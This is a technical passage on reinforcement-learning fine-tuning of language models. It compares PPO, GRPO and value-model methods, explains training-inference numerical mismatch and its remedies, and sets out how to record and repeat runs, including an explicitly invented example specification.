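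*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for a method with a value model. The method, SAO, samples one response per prompt and uses it as soon as it is finished, whereas GRPO waits for the slowest response in each group. With 128 responses per update, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 83.6% on four maths benchmarks when trained with SAO, and 79.6% when trained with GRPO using the same limits on the probability ratios. On a set of software-engineering tasks, the scores were 29.8% for SAO and 27.0% for GRPO. Most of the maths scores are averages over 16 evaluation runs, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

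A value model alone was not enough in those experiments. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and VAPO, an existing PPO variant, soon collapsed too. SAO updates the value model twice per batch, keeps its attention layers frozen and trains it beforehand on a large amount of data. Removing either the second update or the freezing lowered the results.

### What developers now use

Most recent work has moved away from value models, as Jiang and colleagues' survey also found. In January 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The developers avoided a neural reward model because it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) links Alibaba's Qwen3 models to GSPO, a method related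 to GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole response instead of one per token.

Researchers have started using value models again for long tasks. The training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, includes Hou and colleagues' method. *T1* (2026) describes a terminal agent trained with PPO and a separate, full-size value model. In its trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the value model's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. At −39, the predictions were far worse than a constant. *EasyPPO* (2026) also focuses on stabilising the value model, for coding, maths and search tasks. It excludes responses that exceed the length limit from the policy's update but still uses them to update the value model.

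A method's inclusion in a software library is weaker evidence that people use it. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) tracks when seven open-source frameworks added new methods. verl added one called OPO four days after its publication, while TRL took 13 months to add another, so inclusion may show only that somebody contributed the code.

PPO against a learned reward model is much harder to find in current accounts of major models. Yan and colleagues called PPO the standard for online alignment in research and industry in 2025, but the work they cite for this dates from 2022 and 2024. None of the 2026 model descriptions above reports using PPO with a learned reward model, though developers that keep their methods private may still use it. In published work, it is now used mainly in studies of reward models and over-optimisation (such as *RewardBench 2*), in research on faster training,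 and as a baseline for newer methods. OpenRLHF still documents a complete command for it.

A team that already has a fixed reward model can try best-of-n first, because it takes no training and shows whether the reward model picks better answers. If it does, RLOO is a sensible next step, because with the same reward, reference model and β it has the same optimal policy as PPO and one less network to train. PPO is worth the extra work when the team can use only small batches or one response per prompt, when responses are long enough for credit assignment within them to matter, or when the aim is to reproduce an earlier PPO result. A fair comparison of RLOO and PPO uses the same computing budget and number of tuning runs for each, and tests several seeds of both on prompts that neither has used.

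## Making a run repeatable and recording it

A second PPO run with the same seed usually gives a different policy, because PPO magnifies small rounding differences. A useful record therefore includes the seed, the software, the hardware, and how much the result changed when the team repeated the run.

### What a seed controls

| Source of variation | Does the seed control it? | What another team needs |
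|---|---|---|
| Order of SFT examples | Yes, with the same code and data | Example identifiers in training order |
| Starting values of a new adapter or value head | Yes, with the same code | The starting weights, or the rule and the seed |
| Order of PPO prompts | Yes, with the same code and number of GPUs | Prompt identifiers in training order |
| Sampling of responses | Partly | Temperature, and a seed for each response |
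| Arithmetic that depends on the batch | No | Software that gives the same result for any batch |
| Parallel layout | No | The number of GPUs and how the software divides the work |
| Software versions | No | A container image with every library installed |

The order of the SFT examples matters because the learning rate changes during training. If the rate falls to zero along a cosine curve over a single epoch, the model trains on the last tenth of the examples at less than 2.5% of the peak rate. Prompt order probably mattered less in the PPO runs of Huang and colleagues because, although the learning rate fell linearly, each prompt was used eight or nine times.

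Random starting values matter only for a new LoRA adapter or a value model with a new output layer, not for a value model copied from the reward model.

Changing the hardware can change a run's random choices even when the seed stays the same. Many programs give each GPU its own seed, so the same script draws different random numbers on four GPUs than on eight. If responses share one random number generator, a response that ends early can also change the numbers used for the others. Giving each response its own seed avoids this.

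### From a rounding difference to a different policy

A small example shows how rounding makes a sum depend on its order. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

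Thinking Machines found that a language model's outputs vary during text generation because the batch size changes, not because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. When the batch size changes, the GPU divides long sums into different parts, which changes the result. During PPO, the batch size can change from moment to moment as some responses finish before others. The order in which cores finish does matter in the backward pass, where common attention code adds some numbers in that order.

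Thinking Machines also asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged in a sentence about Richard Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

PPO samples at a higher temperature, so rounding can change a token even when the top two probabilities are not close. Suppose rounding shifts 0.001 of the probability from one token to another at each step, and a batch has 512 responses of 35 tokens. About 18 responses in the first batch would change, even with the same random numbers.

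Those changes affect the rest of the batch. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the code compares each score with the average, which is 3. If one changed token lowers the last score from 6 to 2, the average falls to 2. The response that scored 3 is now above average, so PPO makes it more likely, even though its text and score are the same. After the update, every weight in the policy is slightly different, so the next batch is sampled from different probabilities. The difference also persists in the optimiser's running averages.

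Keeping the initial difference very small does not help much. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) changed one number in a model's first layer by the smallest possible amount. The resulting differences in log-probabilities on later tokens were 69% to 91% as large as the usual differences between separate sampling and training programs. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, so a tiny change can alter which sub-networks a token goes through. Other models may be less sensitive.

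The parallel layout has a similar effect. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every weight matrix and combine their results. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with four different GPU counts and three batch sizes, using the same random seed throughout. On one set of maths problems, the 12 combinations gave 12 different responses to each problem.

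Different software can change the result of a training run. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with the same version of GRPO in two libraries. Accuracy on the training problems peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat. They suspect the gap arose because the libraries divide work between GPUs differently, although some of it could be ordinary variation between runs.

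Short outputs are easier to repeat exactly. Li Chen and colleagues tested one trained policy three times on different H100 GPUs, always taking the most likely token, and it clicked correctly on 278 of 510 screens each time. A click takes few tokens to write, so rounding is less likely to change it.

### Why on-policy training becomes off-policy

Large PPO runs usually sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another, because each is faster at its task. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. This problem is called training–inference mismatch.

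Training is on-policy if the responses come from the policy that the update is about to change, and off-policy if they come from a different one. PPO assumes that the first update on each batch is on-policy. With a mismatch, it is already slightly off-policy. Let μ be the sampling program's probability for a token and π_old the training program's probability with the same weights. The ratio between the new policy and the one that wrote the response then has two factors:

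π_new/μ = (π_new/π_old) · (π_old/μ) = wₜ·mₜ

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this split to show that PPO's clipping limits wₜ, the change since sampling, but not mₜ, the mismatch.

For example, suppose there are two possible tokens. The sampling program gives the first a probability of 0.40 and the training program gives it 0.42. If both tokens have the same advantage A, the average update should be zero, because neither token is better. With the training program's probability written as σ(θ), the average gradient is instead

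A·(0.40 − 0.42) = −0.02·A

The update changes the policy even though nothing in the scores justifies the change. Multiplying each token's contribution by mₜ brings the average back to zero.

The usual PPO check can miss this problem. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) points out that wₜ starts at exactly 1 if the training program supplies both of its probabilities, however large the mismatch is. To detect the mismatch, a team has to save the sampling program's log-probabilities and compare them with the training program's before the first update.

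Mismatch is more serious for long responses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ke and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.00065 nats per token between the two programs. At that rate, the divergence adds up to 0.03 nats over a 53-token summary and 6.7 nats over a 10,240-token solution, the longest they allowed.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a set-up in which the training and inference programs agreed exactly, and found that small numerical differences alone can make training collapse. Zhu and colleagues saw a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a maths competition collapse from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. The mismatch started to rise 12 to 28 steps before the score changed, so it is worth plotting during a run.

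*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch is an optimisation problem as well as a rounding problem, and that it grows as the gradients get noisier. Lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly got longer stabilised training and reduced the mismatch. The two explanations are compatible because rounding can create the mismatch while the learning rate affects how much it grows.

### Remedies and their costs

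| Remedy | Measured benefit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines | 1,000 identical answers instead of 80 different ones | 42 to 55 seconds for a test that normally took 26 |
| Tree-based kernels, Zhang and colleagues | One response per problem across 12 configurations | 22% to 63% more time to generate responses |
| FP16 instead of BF16, Qi and colleagues | Mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller | No loss of speed |
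| Importance weights | Prevented collapse in some runs and only delayed it in others | 15% to 21% more time per step in tests by Zhu and colleagues |
| Aligned rounding, Ke and colleagues | No collapse in four models that had collapsed without it | 5% to 11% more time for the forward and backward passes |
| Unimatch, Zhu and colleagues | Identical probabilities across layouts, and no collapse in 300 steps | 0.98 to 1.04 times the normal step time, and 21% to 34% more peak memory in training |

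**Batch-invariant kernels.** A batch-invariant kernel is a small GPU program that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. This makes sampling repeatable on one GPU layout, but using more GPUs can still change the result. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average number of different responses only from 12 to about 8. Their tree-based kernels also fix the order in which GPUs combine results. In a short GRPO run on school maths, accuracy reached 73% with both kinds of kernel, 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with neither.

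**FP16.** BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, but FP16 can't store numbers above about 65,500. Small gradients can also round to zero in FP16, so the training software multiplies the loss by a large number, then divides the gradients by the same number before the update. Most training libraries can do this automatically.

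Qi and colleagues tested BF16 and FP16 on 1,460 maths problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Ordinary GRPO collapsed in BF16, whereas training in FP16 solved about 99% of them. A LoRA run also collapsed in BF16 after about 600 steps but stayed stable in FP16. FP16 is probably the easiest fix to try, but it only reduces the mismatch and does not make two runs identical.

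**Importance weights.** The simplest correction multiplies each token's policy loss by

min(mₜ, C)

where C limits the largest weight. At C = 2, a token with a mismatch ratio of 1.05 counts 5% more, and one with a ratio of 5 counts twice as much. The limit stops a few tokens from dominating the update, but it also leaves some of the bias in place. Correcting each token separately also doesn't account for the different probability of reaching that point in the response. Using one ratio for the whole response does, but that ratio varies much more.

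The results are mixed. Thinking Machines found that a correction was enough to prevent collapse. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses in an 8-bit format. Accuracy fell without token weights but matched ordinary BF16 training with them. In the 30-billion-parameter run by Zhu and colleagues, token weights delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. When Qi and colleagues used a whole-response correction, training was stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95%, compared with 99% with FP16.

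These weights should take less extra compute in the PPO loop described earlier. Much of the usual extra compute goes to a pass that calculates π_old, which that loop already runs, so the team only has to save μ during sampling. But the weights correct only the policy loss, so the value model still trains on responses sampled under slightly different probabilities.

**Aligned rounding.** A program can round after every operation or only at the end of a group of operations. In BF16, 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 if the program rounds after the addition, and 1 if it rounds only at the end. Ke and colleagues changed the training program to round at the same points as the sampling program in three parts of the model.

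This prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they trained, even though it reduced the per-token KL by only 9% to 26% in the three they measured. Changing only the part that encodes token positions also worked and added 1% to 2% to the forward and backward passes. The average mismatch therefore predicts collapse poorly. The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, and none was a mixture of experts, so the result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that partial fixes left much of the mismatch in a larger model.

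Unimatch, a system by Zhu and colleagues, removes the need for a fixed order of addition. It either has each GPU compute complete sums or converts partial sums to integers, which give the same total in any order. In a 300-step run, the sampling and training programs used different layouts, but their results matched exactly on all 16.6 billion response tokens. With ordinary software, the results differed on 88% of tokens.

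Each main configuration was run only once, but the final maths accuracy was 36.7% with Unimatch and 2.2% without it. A combination of existing corrections, starting from a checkpoint shortly before the collapse, reached 35.8% but made each step take 35% to 47% longer.

Even Unimatch does not guarantee the same final weights on every layout. It exactly matches the probabilities but not all the gradients, and the attention gradients still depend on how the software splits long sequences between GPUs. It also requires special code for each type of operation, written for one generation of NVIDIA GPUs.

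The teams in the table mostly tested their remedies with GRPO or similar methods on maths problems, with rewards for correct answers. None tested its remedy using PPO with a value model and a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues used PPO and learned reward models over several seeds, but did not test a remedy for mismatch. The arithmetic problem also exists in PPO, but its effect may be smaller when responses are short. For a summarisation run, logging the mismatch and using FP16 or importance weights seems enough unless the mismatch starts to grow. Long responses and mixture-of-experts models justify more demanding fixes.

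### How many times to repeat each stage

Since exact repetition is so difficult, a team should measure how much its result varies. It can repeat PPO from one SFT checkpoint or repeat both stages. Suppose it runs SFT a times and PPO b times from each SFT model. If the two sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average result is

σ_SFT²/a + σ_PPO²/(a·b)

σ_SFT is the standard deviation between SFT models, and σ_PPO is the standard deviation between PPO runs from the same SFT model. Adding PPO runs from one SFT model reduces only the σ_PPO term. The table shows three ways to use eight PPO runs if σ_SFT is 3 points and σ_PPO is 4 points.

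| SFT runs | PPO runs from each | Standard error for the whole recipe | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.3 points | How much PPO varies from this checkpoint |
| 4 | 2 | 2.1 points | Roughly how much each stage contributes |
| 8 | 1 | 1.8 points | How much the whole recipe varies, but not why |

The first plan can be misleading because its eight results contain no variation between SFT models, so they would give an estimated standard error of only 1.4 points.

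Repeating SFT takes very little compute compared with repeating PPO. At the earlier estimates of 3 units of work per SFT example and 29 per PPO response, the SFT stage of Huang and colleagues took about 0.35 million units and PPO took 29 million. Training a new SFT model for every PPO run would therefore add about 1% to the total. Using only one SFT model to measure the whole recipe is hard to justify unless SFT is much larger than PPO.

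Repeating only PPO is the right choice if the claim concerns a particular published SFT checkpoint, and it is also useful for comparing two PPO settings. Starting both settings from the same few SFT models cancels differences between those models that affect both settings equally, but a single SFT model could favour one setting by chance.

Li Chen and colleagues started all three GRPO seeds from the same SFT checkpoint, so their claim that the results are effectively reproducible across seeds applies only to the GRPO stage. Huang and colleagues repeated SFT, reward model training and PPO, so their results cover more of the recipe, but they can't be used to identify which stage caused the two failures among the smallest models.

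Detecting rare failures takes more runs than estimating an average. If each run has a one in four chance of collapsing, three runs will all succeed 42% of the time, and eight will all succeed 10% of the time. Two PPO runs from each of four SFT models is a good plan if the team has the compute. With fewer runs, the team should use a new SFT model for each PPO run and report every result, including the failures.

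### A worked record

The sentence "we fine-tuned on a small sample, then ran PPO with pre-trained reward models" omits almost everything another team needs to repeat the run. The next table ranks the missing information by how much it could change the conclusion. The ranking is a judgement, because the experiments behind it used different models and measures.

| Rank | Missing information | Evidence that it matters |
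|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reward models, and how the code reads, scales and combines their scores | With 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues got PPO results from 38.0 to 60.7, compared with 54.1 before PPO |
| 2 | β, the learning rate, the length of the run and the rule for choosing a checkpoint | In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained for one epoch with a weak penalty had a 0.1% win rate against its SFT model |
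| 3 | The test prompts, the judge and any correction for length | In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, a gain of 9.2 points for Llama 3 8B became a loss of 0.5 after correcting for length |
| 4 | The base model, the SFT examples and the amount of SFT | With SFT sets of equal size, Hu and colleagues got models that used tools in 75% or 5% of responses after reinforcement learning |
| 5 | The number of runs and any failures | Two of the smallest policies trained by Huang and colleagues won less than 20% of comparisons with human-written summaries |
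| 6 | The PPO prompts, the sampling settings and the treatment of unfinished responses | Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 can make a 1% token seven times rarer |
| 7 | The value model, advantage settings and clipping | Reward whitening shortened summaries and lowered win rates |
| 8 | The software, numerical precision and GPU layout | Zhu and colleagues ended with accuracies of 36.7% or 2.2%, depending on whether the sampling and training programs agreed |

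The last item belongs near the top for long responses or mixture-of-experts models. It ranks low here because the example below uses short summaries and a dense model.

Here is a complete specification for an invented run that trains a model to summarise Reddit posts. Many of the PPO settings come from Huang and colleagues. The reward models and their scores are made up. Where the table mentions a name or revision, a real record would give the exact one.

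| Rank | Specification |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reward model A scores general quality and B scores faithfulness. The record gives the revision and checksum of each. The code converts responses to plain text, applies each reward model's own template and reads the score at the end token. The combined reward is 0.7·(A − 1.2)/1.1 + 0.3·(B + 0.4)/0.6, without clipping. The constants are the mean scores and the typical standard deviations within a prompt, from ten SFT responses to each of 500 PPO prompts. They stay fixed. |
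| 2 | β = 0.05, with the k1 penalty in the per-token rewards and the SFT model as the reference. PPO uses 1,953 batches of 512 responses, with four passes over each batch and one update per pass. The optimiser is AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate that falls linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to zero. The team saves a checkpoint every 100 batches and keeps the one with the best win rate on 256 validation prompts. |
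| 3 | A named version of an AI judge compares the policy with its SFT model on 1,000 unused prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The team reports win rates with and without a correction for length. Both models use a temperature of 0. |
| 4 | A named revision of Pythia 2.8B, trained on 12,800 filtered TL;DR summaries for two epochs in batches of 128. The learning rate follows a cosine curve from 10⁻⁵ to zero over 200 updates. The loss covers the response and its end token. The team keeps the last checkpoint. |
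| 5 | Four SFT seeds and two PPO seeds for each, with all eight results reported. |
| 6 | The 103,922 TL;DR training prompts outside the SFT sample, reshuffled after each pass. Prompts over 512 tokens lose their last paragraph. Responses have a limit of 53 tokens and use a temperature of 0.7 with no other sampling filter. An unfinished response gets −3 instead of the combined reward. |
| 7 | A separate value model that starts from the SFT model with a new output layer and trains alone for ten extra batches first. γ = 1, λ = 0.95, both clipping ranges are 0.2 and the value loss has a weight of 0.1. The code whitens advantages over each batch but does not whiten rewards. Dropout is off. |
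| 8 | Exact versions of the sampling and training programs, the GPU model and the layout of each program. Both use FP16, and the training program keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Importance weights have a limit of 2, and the log includes the mismatch for every batch. |

Another team can check the reward formula by hand. Raw scores of 2.3 from A and 0.2 from B should give a combined reward of exactly 1.

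Huang and colleagues released their code, model checkpoints and training logs, which is a good minimum. A full release for the invented run would contain:

- every SFT checkpoint used for PPO, and the selected policy from each run
- the reward model weights, or their exact revisions and checksums if the licence doesn't allow copying
- a file of test responses with the correct token IDs and reward scores
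- the SFT and PPO identifiers in training order, with all the seeds
- the code, a container image and the complete settings, including every default
- logs for all eight runs, with the test responses and the judge's decisions
- the first PPO batch, with its tokens, both programs' log-probabilities, rewards, values and advantages

If the reward models are already public, the SFT checkpoints are the most useful files to release, because they let another team test PPO without first reproducing SFT. Each checkpoint takes about 5.6 GB in a 16-bit format. The first PPO batch takes less than 1 MB and lets another team find the first step at which its calculations differ from the original run.
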